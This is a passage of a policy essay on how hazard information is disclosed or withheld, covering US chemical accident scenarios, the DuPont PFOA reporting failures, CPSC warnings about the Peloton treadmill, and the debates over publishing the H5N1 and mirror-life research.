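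The Toxics Release Inventory only partly fits this account. Managers compare their company's ranking with their competitors', and the economist Nicholas Sanders found that additional data changed what households believed about local pollution. But few people consult chemical release data when choosing a home. The figures can take up to 18 months to appear, and they give pounds released without showing how toxic each chemical is. Communities with more money, education and environmental activism are better able to put pressure on a plant, according to Cohen, so the people most exposed may be the least able to use what they learn.

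### Scenarios that covered a million people

The inventory also did little about the danger that had prompted it. It counts releases that have already happened, most of them routine, so a tank that might kill thousands but has never leaked adds nothing to the total. Congress addressed such tanks in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Facilities holding more than a threshold amount of certain toxic or flammable substances had to send the EPA a risk management plan by June 1999. The plan had to cover the facility's accident history, prevention measures and emergency response, as well as a worst-case scenario.

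To produce the scenario for a toxic gas, a company assumes that its largest vessel empties within ten minutes in still, stable air that disperses the gas slowly. It calculates how far the gas could travel before becoming too dilute to cause serious injury, draws a circle of that radius around the plant and counts the residents inside. With a radius of five miles and 2,000 people per square mile, the count is about 157,000. But the wind would carry the gas in one direction, and a cloud covering a 20-degree slice of the circle would reach only about 8,700 of those people. The larger figure covers everyone who might be affected and should therefore know what to do, but it is badly misleading as a forecast of casualties.

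Some of these circles contained a million people or more. The EPA wanted to publish the scenarios online, arguing that residents had a right to see them and that publicity would push companies toward safer methods. It had some evidence for the second claim, because under a similar law in New Jersey, 80 percent of water treatment plants had stopped using hazardous chlorine gas or had cut their stocks below the reporting threshold. Cutting stocks was a real safety gain, since a smaller stock of chlorine can poison fewer people. In Bennear's study, by contrast, falling below a threshold could make a small improvement look like a large one.

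The FBI and other security agencies objected to publishing the scenarios. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1998 attacks on US embassies in East Africa, they feared that anyone in the world could search the scenarios anonymously for the plant where an attack would kill the most people. This was an unusual information hazard because the danger came from putting thousands of scenarios in one place, where an attacker could rank them. The scenarios did not explain how to breach a tank.

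### The compromise of 1999

In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted public access to the accident scenarios but not to the rest of each plan.

| Information | What the public could see | What officials could see |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals on site, past accidents, prevention and emergency programs | All of it, since the law did not restrict it. The EPA put it online, then removed it after September 11, 2001 | All of it |
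| Accident scenarios, with the distance the chemical could travel and the population at risk | Paper copies in about 50 federal reading rooms, after showing identification and without copying them | The full scenarios, for official use. Those who willfully released them without authority faced fines |
| Whether a particular address could be affected | An answer from an EPA lookup service | The same, plus the scenario behind it |

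A visitor to a reading room could see the scenarios for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country, plus those for every facility whose danger zone reached the area where the visitor lived or worked. Companies could still publish their own scenarios and had to hold a public meeting to explain them.

The law also ordered two assessments, both finished in 2000. The Justice Department found that gathering otherwise public data in one place would help criminals choose targets. The EPA found that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe. Both findings can be true, so the choice depended on how large each effect was, and neither agency had good data on that.

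In principle, the compromise separated the public's needs from an attacker's fairly well, because a family needs the scenarios only for the few plants that could harm it, while an attacker looking for the deadliest target wants all of them. But a reading room might be hours away, and residents had to know it existed. Beierle reports that most local planning committees had received no requests from citizens for risk management information. He argues that the restrictions cut out the journalists and campaign groups who usually bring such information to a community, leaving the companies as its main source.

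The committees were supposed to fill that gap, but a 2023 survey found that about 1,236 of them, roughly a third, were inactive or of unknown status, while 2,554 were active. In the vaccine cases, Merck could rely on the CDC to warn families because the agency had promised to do so, but an inactive committee gives residents no comparable assurance.

The plans may still have improved safety by making companies examine their own plants. The share of water utilities using chlorine gas fell from 87 percent in 1989 to 84 percent in 1998, while the share using a safer liquid substitute rose from 7 to 20 percent. Many observers thought utilities were switching to avoid having to file a plan. Nobody knows whether full publication would have made them switch faster.

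### West and Crosby

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three other people, injuring more than 260, and wrecking a nursing home, an apartment building and a school. The company had filed a risk management plan for ammonia gas, but ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list of substances that required one.

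Putting West's restricted scenario online would therefore have warned residents about the wrong hazard. The useful document was the chemical inventory required by the 1986 law, in which the company had reported to the state that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Residents could have asked for the inventory, and officials already had it. Yet the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the firefighters had too little training and planning for an explosion of this kind. Someone needed to use the inventory to instruct them to stay back and clear the nearby buildings.

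Texas then made chemical inventories harder to get. In 2014 its attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could withhold them on security grounds, and suggested that residents ask the companies directly. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had set the fire at West on purpose, though others dispute that finding. Arson would support Abbott's security argument if the arsonist had used published chemical data, but no one has shown this. The firefighters needed to know what was in the building whether or not the fire was arson.

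Four years later, Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, near Houston. The water knocked out the main and backup power that kept the plant's organic peroxides cold. When these chemicals warm up, they decompose and catch fire. Officials evacuated more than 200 people living within a mile and a half of the plant before the first trailer of peroxides burned on August 31, 2017. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, many of them police officers and other responders who had been on a highway through the evacuation zone.

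The peroxides, too, were outside the risk management rules. The plant's worst-case scenario involved sulfur dioxide and, according to news reports during the flood, could reach more than a million people. Arkema declined to release its full chemical inventory during the emergency, citing security. That argument was weak by then, because the public already knew where the plant was and that it was about to burn. People deciding whether to close their windows or leave needed to know what would be in the smoke.

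In both accidents, the official list of worst cases left out the chemicals that burned, and the information that the people closest to the fire lacked would have been of little use to a terrorist. So neither accident shows that the reading rooms led to deaths. But the accidents do undermine the idea that the main choice was whether to restrict the scenarios. Congress and the agencies had spent years arguing about who could read them and had given less attention to whether they described the right dangers.

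### The rules after 2017

The explosion in West, Texas, prompted President Obama to order a review of chemical safety, which led to a new EPA rule in January 2017. The rule let anyone ask a facility for information about the hazards its plan covered and gave the facility 45 days to reply. It would not have helped Arkema's neighbors learn about the peroxides, because it applied only to processes already covered by the program. Most of the rule never took effect. In 2019 the first Trump administration repealed the duty to answer requests, arguing that the rule had given too little weight to security, but kept a requirement to hold a public meeting after a serious accident.

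The Biden administration restored the duty in 2024 and limited it to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility. The EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance. Companies have until May 2027 to comply. The agency also launched an online Public Data Tool that mapped nearly 12,000 facilities. It showed most of the information that the 1999 law had left unrestricted, but not the accident scenarios, which stayed in the reading rooms.

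The tool was online for just over a year. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and late on a Friday in April it took the tool down, after chemical industry lobbyists had asked for its removal (The Lever, *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark*, 2025). The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, a group of health, labor and environmental organizations, urged the agency to restore it (2025) and later published its own map showing how close the facilities are to schools and hospitals (Environmental Protection Network, *Public Resource*). Because the data had already been public for a year, removing it from a government website inconvenienced residents more than it hindered determined attackers.

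In February 2026 the EPA proposed changing the rules again. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would no longer require companies to answer neighbors' requests for information. The agency would publish the information itself through a reduced version of the tool, which would list each facility's regulated substances, accident history, emergency contacts and scheduled drills. The tool would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name. The agency also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently instead.

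Moving the duty from companies to the EPA has advantages. Residents would not have to identify themselves to the plant they are worried about, and the same facts would be available for every facility in the same form. The agency estimates the savings at about $12.7 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per facility. But the proposal would end the duty to provide information in other languages. Removing the map also seems a mistake. An attacker could still search one county after another, while a family near a county line may never think to look up a plant on the other side.

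The proposal itself contains evidence against the security argument. The EPA writes that it knows of no new data linking publication of the plans to crime or deliberate releases. It cites a database of 84 intentional incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites, which includes no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. By comparison, companies in the program have reported more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the campaign group Earthjustice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the most sensitive scenarios were in reading rooms for most of that time, and one successful attack could kill more people than all the accidents together. It supports publishing chemical names and accident records, which were online for part of the period without any known attack, more than it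 supports publishing the scenarios.

The tool was still offline in July 2026, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. Residents could visit a reading room, look up an address or file a freedom of information request. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year, but in late September Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal. Companies, states and environmental groups have sued over each version of the rules, and Sidley expects them to do so again, according to its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

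### Europe's duty to inform without being asked

The European law on major chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The current directive, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and requires every site it covers to keep certain information permanently available to the public, including online. The information includes which dangerous substances the site holds, how residents will hear of an accident, and a simple description of what the site does.

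For sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, the public must also be able to read a summary of the main types of accident that could happen and the measures to control them. At least every five years, everyone likely to be affected by an accident, including schools and hospitals, must receive clear information on what to do, "without having to request it". Authorities can withhold details for reasons such as public security or trade secrets. The directive does not require anyone to publish the number of people at risk.

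European residents receive a general description of the danger and instructions for responding to it, while Americans who visit a reading room can see precisely how far a worst-case accident could reach and how many people live within that distance. The European version is more useful for most families because it reaches them before they know they need it. It also gives an attacker little help in ranking targets. The American scenario is better for an engineer or campaigner who wants to challenge a company's calculations.

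Two incidents in France tested this approach, one on security and the other on safety. In June 2015 a delivery driver murdered his employer and then tried to blow up a gas plant covered by the directive at Saint-Quentin-Fallavier. He already had access to the site, so hiding the public summary would not have stopped him. In September 2019 a fire at a Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen, which was subject to the stricter duties, sent a cloud of black smoke over the city. The fire began before three in the morning, but the prefect, the state's local representative, waited until nearly eight to have the sirens sounded because, he said, he wanted to avoid a panic. Residents then spent days asking what had burned.

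## PFOA: a legal duty to tell the regulator, and residents who were not told

Residents can't see or taste a few parts per billion of a chemical in their tap water, so they depend on someone testing it and telling them the result. Europe's rules on major accidents make sure that neighbors are told about the danger directly. For dangers that develop slowly, the main American law requires companies to tell a federal agency, but not the neighbors. The law's best-known failure involved PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, also called C8), which the American company DuPont used to make Teflon.

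### A duty to one official

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Administrator of the EPA, unless it knows that the Administrator already has adequate information. In its guidance, the EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days.

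EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The company may not weigh the risk against the chemical's economic benefits. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the duty to report applies without evidence that people are exposed, because the chemical is on the market. The duty covers what a prudent company would know, but it does not require anyone to search for information or carry out a risk assessment. It therefore lacks the companion duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan calls for when arguing about liability.

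The EPA's enforcement chief, Nakayama (2005), explained in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* that Congress wanted the EPA to learn of risks so that it could protect the public. Section 8(e) does not require the company to tell the people exposed, who must rely on the ordinary tort duty to warn. The EPA can publish the reports, as it did for decades, because companies generally can't keep their health studies confidential.

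The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) revealed that the agency had posted no new reports since January 2019. The employee who updated the database had retired, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022). The EPA resumed posting in February 2022, less than a month after an advocacy group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), sued for the records. PEER said that the agency had also stopped loading the reports into its internal databases, which made them hard to use for EPA scientists assessing the same chemicals.

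### What DuPont learned, and when

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at its Washington Works plant, on the West Virginia side of the Ohio River. The chemical does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the river and landfills, according to *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), which reviewed thousands of company documents disclosed in lawsuits.

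In March 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA appeared to have damaged the eyes of unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant employees. One woman had 78 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA, and her baby's umbilical cord had 55 ppb, so the chemical had crossed the placenta. Of seven babies the company monitored, two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit. The following year it sent the EPA data showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats but left out the human results.

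Section 8(e) does not require proof that a chemical causes harm. Birth defects in two of seven babies cannot prove that a chemical caused them, and later studies failed to reproduce the eye damage in rats. But a company that moves its own staff because of such evidence can hardly argue that it had no need to report it.

In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from homes, shops and public fountains. They found PFOA in Lubeck, West Virginia, and across the river in Little Hocking, Ohio. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping, but the executives carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that the executives consciously chose to harm anyone. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term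 exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, though it omitted key facts about the chemical.

That excuse became harder to sustain in June 1991, when DuPont adopted a guideline that drinking water should contain no more than 1 ppb of PFOA. It had already found up to 3.8 ppb in Lubeck tap water. DuPont had bought the town's contaminated wells, and the water district had drilled new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. That June, DuPont found 2.4 ppb in one of the new wells.

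DuPont later argued that the EPA already knew enough, because a 1990 letter to the agency's waste program had mentioned PFOA in the Lubeck wells. The EPA replied in its complaint that the letter gave the impression of a small leak that was over, and did not reveal that the chemical was in people's tap water. An office within an agency can receive part of the information about a risk without having reason to act on it.

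### The farmers' lawyer

The Tennants farmed near a DuPont landfill and lost their cattle in the 1990s after the animals drank from a creek. Local regulators told the family that they were taking poor care of the herd. The Tennants sued, and their lawyer, Robert Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies, found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of pages. DuPont had to give its opponents the pregnancy data in September 2000 but still did not send the data to the EPA. Bilott sent the data to the agency on March 6, 2001.

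The EPA began its case in 2004 and settled in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, including $1.25 million on chemistry teaching in local schools. The Los Angeles Times reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* that the company admitted no liability. The penalty was the largest the EPA had obtained without going to court. But the maximum for withholding the pregnancy data alone was $183.8 million, at $25,000 and later $27,500 for each of 7,204 days. Nakayama defended the lower figure by citing the risk of losing. For example, a judge might have applied the five-year limit on old violations, which could have cut that maximum to $16.6 million.

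### What the penalty implies for deterrence

DuPont's managers estimated in 1984 that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million in profit at risk each year. The full $16.5 million settlement equals one or two months of that profit, and less after adjusting for inflation.

Shapira and Zingales also compared the cost of the incinerator with everything DuPont had paid over PFOA by 2017, including damages to residents. The incinerator would have cost about $19 million in 1984, counting its future running costs. The payments came to more than $1 billion, but they were so far in the future that they were worth only about $100 million in 1984. (At the 9.8 percent interest rate used in the calculation, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents.) If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the incinerator saves money only if

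*p* × $100 million > $19 million

which means that *p* must be above 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives would have put it that high, because exposure took a run of luck. The residents needed Bilott, candid emails that DuPont's staff did not expect anyone to read, and a new West Virginia rule that let exposed people sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. They also needed clients willing to spend settlement money on research. Four independent events with even odds would all happen only 6.25 percent of the time. Those odds are illustrative, and some other chain of accidents might have exposed the company instead.

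The penalty for failing to report was a much weaker deterrent than the damages. Discounted in the same way, the $16.5 million penalty in 2005 was worth about $2.3 million in 1984. If reporting would have led the EPA to insist on the incinerator, DuPont would have saved money by staying silent, even knowing it would be caught.

Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions may give companies more reason to hide evidence, which is a good objection to relying on larger fines for pollution. Larger fines for concealment discourage hiding evidence only if somebody is likely to find out. Shapira and Zingales therefore favor letting whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

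Companies in the industry often failed to report to the EPA. When the agency offered reduced penalties for overdue reports in 1991, companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Enforcement seems to have had some effect too, since Nakayama noted a significant increase in reports after the agency filed its complaint against DuPont.

### What residents did with the information

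Residents brought a class action over their drinking water. DuPont settled it for a reported $107 million and agreed to pay up to about $350 million more for health research and medical monitoring. Bilott's team used settlement money to offer $400 to each resident who gave blood and answered questions. About 69,000 people took part in 2005 and 2006. Their blood averaged 83 ppb of PFOA, compared with 2 to 5 ppb in the general population, according to the Vermont Department of Health.

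Three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, then studied whether PFOA had made people ill. By 2012 they had found a "probable link", meaning a connection was more likely than not, with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The West Virginia Record reported in *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* that class members gave up claims for any disease the panel did not link to PFOA, so the study could have helped DuPont. In a later review, *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*, Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the panel had no unexposed group for comparison. The panel could still compare people with very high and fairly low exposure.

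About 3,500 people had claims for the linked diseases. Several early trials ended in awards of $1.6 million to $12.5 million. In February 2017, DuPont settled all the claims for $670.7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

The residents supplied evidence about human health that neither DuPont nor the EPA had produced in half a century. If they had known earlier, they could also have protected themselves by drinking bottled water or pressing for the carbon filters that local water systems eventually installed.

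A company that broke its duty to the EPA might well have broken a duty to residents too. Under section 8(e), a company reports only when it judges a risk to be substantial, so outsiders can't tell when a report is missing. A duty to publish test results regularly, modeled on the annual emission reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, would be harder to evade because outsiders would notice a missing result.

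### From 150 parts per billion to 0.004

Officials knew about PFOA before they became strict about it. In 2002 a team working under a state order decided that DuPont had to provide clean water only where PFOA exceeded 150 ppb, which was 150 times the company's own guideline. The state regulator who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out, which at least raises the suspicion of regulatory capture. The table draws on the EPA's complaint and its *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

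| Year | PFOA in drinking water | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 ppb | DuPont's internal guideline |
| 2002 | 150 ppb | Level for providing clean water near the plant |
| 2006 | 0.5 ppb | Same, under a new EPA order |
| 2009 | 0.4 ppb | Same |
| 2017 | 0.07 ppb | Same |
| 2024 | 0.004 ppb | National limit for public water systems |

Water systems have until April 2029 to meet the national limit. In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting them ask for two more years (*Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels*, 2026). Under the proposal, a system that got the extra time would have to notify the people it serves, according to the Georgia Municipal Association's *EPA Announces Two Proposed PFAS Rules, Plus Additional Compliance Funding* (2026).

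A second proposal would abolish the national limits on several related chemicals, including GenX, which DuPont adopted when it stopped using PFOA in 2013. Neither proposal was final by November 21 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). In August a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to classify PFOA as a hazardous substance (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*). That classification can make polluters pay to clean up PFOA.

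### When the regulator may not speak freely

The EPA could have published DuPont's reports if it had received them, but the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has less freedom to publish what companies report. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the CPSC immediately about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. But under section 6(b), the CPSC must normally give a manufacturer 15 days to comment before naming it publicly, and must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. It generally can't release a section 15(b) report unless the company agrees, the two sides settle on a remedy, the agency files a formal complaint, or it finds that public safety requires a faster warning.

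In March 2021 Peloton learned that a child had died in an accident involving its Tread+ treadmill, which could pull children, pets and objects underneath. Peloton's report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) left out some customers' contact details, which the agency had to subpoena, according to CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023). On April 17, without Peloton's agreement, the agency told people to stop using the machine.

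Section 6(b) required CPSC to include Peloton's reply in its warning, so parents read conflicting claims in one notice about whether the treadmill was safe. Peloton (2021) insisted that owners who followed the instructions and kept children away had no reason to stop using it. On May 5, after one death and 70 other incidents, Peloton agreed to a recall, and its chief executive apologized for the company's first response (National Law Review, *Recall Roundup April 2021*, 2021).

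Manufacturers defend the restriction by saying that a mistaken government warning can ruin a safe product, and that a later correction seldom repairs the damage. They also argue that companies will report problems sooner if they trust the agency to keep the reports confidential while it investigates. Consumer groups reply that people keep using a dangerous product while the lawyers negotiate, and they want Congress to repeal section 6(b). Robert Adler, then the CPSC's acting chairman, sided with the consumer groups. He called the section a "gag order" that often meant weeks of talks before any warning, and said no other federal health and safety agency worked under such a rule.

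The restriction did not keep the dispute private. Hours before the official warning, the Washington Post published a story based on an unnamed official, according to Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021). Giving a company a short time to correct errors is reasonable, but printing its denial inside a safety warning does not make the warning more accurate. The argument about candor is also doubtful, because the EPA obtained its 11,000 overdue reports by reducing penalties while it was already publishing such reports.

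## H5N1 flu and mirror life: warning of a danger without publishing the method

Biologists who discover a danger sometimes can't describe it fully without helping someone to cause it. In two recent cases they tried to publish the warning without the method. In 2011, two finished papers on H5N1 bird flu already contained the dangerous result, and the attempt to withhold the method failed in just over three months. The 2024 warning was about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody can make such an organism yet, so the scientists were much freer to discuss the danger.

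### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 influenza had devastated poultry flocks but infected only a few hundred people, nearly all through contact with birds. More than half of the known patients had died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody was sure whether it could evolve to do so.

That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. The US government had paid for both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*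 and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on biological research that others could misuse, to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) points out that the board had no legal power over the journals. On December 20 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," its chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

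The board wanted health officials to learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, because that made a pandemic more plausible and justified preparing for one. Most officials could act on that news without knowing how the researchers had adapted the virus. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, a research center at the University of Minnesota. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

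### The trouble with approved readers

The board still wanted some researchers to see the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give the full papers to authorized researchers. Laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating could then check their samples for the same changes, and vaccine developers could prepare.

But somebody had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and then stop those people from passing the papers on. A list long enough to be useful would be hard to keep secure. Suppose each reader has a one in 200 chance of leaking the paper, perhaps through a stolen laptop. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 20 readers is 1 − 0.995²⁰, about 10 percent. Among 500 readers it is about 92 percent. The world's flu laboratories, vaccine makers and health ministries could easily have 500 people who need to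 read the paper.

American law had no good category for such a paper either, whereas a statute authorized the reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to classify federally funded basic research if national security requires restricting the results. Classifying these papers would have shut out most of the foreign health officials who needed them. If the papers were restricted but unclassified, they could lose the export-control exemption for open research, and officials might struggle to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for the copies they held.

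The World Health Organization (WHO) also warned in December that the new research could undermine an agreement it had brokered in 2011, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements*. Under the agreement, countries share flu viruses with foreign laboratories and expect benefits such as vaccines in return. A country that had supplied viruses might well stop sharing them if Americans decided whether its scientists could read the results.

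In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they favored publishing both papers in full, but later, and extending the research pause in the meantime. They preferred this delay to releasing partial versions quickly. Keiji Fukuda of the WHO acknowledged the public's concerns but said there was a preference for full disclosure "from a public health perspective" (UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research* (2012)). The group was hardly neutral about whether the work should be published, since it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them.

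### The board reverses itself

The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought the papers would not soon help anyone cause harm, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could help officials judge which natural strains were becoming more dangerous, and that redacting the papers could damage international cooperation. To the minority, Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and they thought his paper would immediately help anyone who wanted to make it. They doubted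 that natural viruses would evolve as the laboratory ones had, and pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

The board's experts disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, and nobody outside the board could help settle the question. For six months the public had Fouchier's frightening description of his virus but not the data behind it. Redaction can leave an exaggerated warning uncorrected, because the details that would correct it are often the ones removed.

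Secrecy affected the reversal too. The board met in closed session, heard a classified briefing and relied partly on unpublished evidence about the virus in nature. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterward that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result. The board did publish its vote and the minority's arguments, so it disclosed far more than the AEC did about its accident estimates.

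Even the majority said that Fouchier should not add information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. The majority and the dissenters both called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, and said that many of the obstacles were legal.

### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government could still stop Fouchier's paper after the Americans had cleared it. European Union rules require a license to export certain goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, was an export. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic scientific research. He first said he would submit the paper without a license, then applied for one under protest and received it in late April 2012. *Nature*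 published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Erasmus challenged the principle in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, finding that the exemption for basic research did not apply because the team had pursued a practical goal. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015 and left the main question open.

The government reasonably argued that an exemption for basic science should not cover instructions for making a weapon. But if scientists need a license to send a manuscript to a journal, the export office also controls who may check the work. Editors and reviewers abroad could not have looked for errors until that office had approved the paper, and it is poorly placed to judge how a flu laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might use the research.

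In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew on this kind of research to publish an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories to look for in H5N1 samples, which supports the majority's claim about surveillance. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but that is weaker evidence in favor of publishing, since few people have both the skill and the wish to try, and a single success could be catastrophic.

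### US rules on high-risk pathogen research

All the members of the NSABB agreed that oversight should improve, and the board had long argued that officials should look for these problems early in the research. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the virus already exists and the team's careers may depend on publishing. As the board met in March 2012, the government issued a policy directing agencies to check the research they fund for such risks, before and during the work. Two years later there was still no consensus on how to oversee this research, as Ehrlich wrote in *H5N1* (2014).

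In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. These experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and had the health department review the riskiest proposals one by one. A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

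The current approach comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy's start date. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that the administration considers a concern or that lack adequate oversight. It required agencies to suspend other federally funded work of this kind at least until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

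The order also called for a public source of information about these research programs, including privately funded ones as far as the law allows. A register like that would tell the public about a risk without revealing the method, and would do so much earlier than a redacted paper. Residents could learn that a laboratory was working on a dangerous virus, and question the work, before there were any results to redact.

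### A warning about something nobody can make

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by molecular shape, and many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria recognize their prey the same way, so they might fail to detect or kill a mirror bacterium.

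In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

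Chemists at Purdue University had briefly raised the danger of mirror life in 1992. But when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, they recommended mirror bacteria, and the foundation awarded about $4 million. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was at the meeting, later said that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

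Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. The problem was new to all of them in some way, and none could reassure him.

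Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and others, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who held part of the 2019 grant. Through late 2023 and early 2024 they asked a range of experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten all life. They kept the early conversations private, partly because they did not want to alarm people unnecessarily or look like cranks.

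The group told officials next, in the second half of 2024, while it was writing its report. Relman briefed the White House, members of the defense community and the National Security Agency. Others spoke to American research agencies, the United Nations, the governments of the United Kingdom and Singapore, and funders in Brazil. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. That December, 38 authors published the warning in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report.

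The scientists disclosed the risk in stages, first to experts, then to officials and finally to the public. Officials had some months to prepare but could not have suppressed the warning, because the scientists had already decided to publish it.

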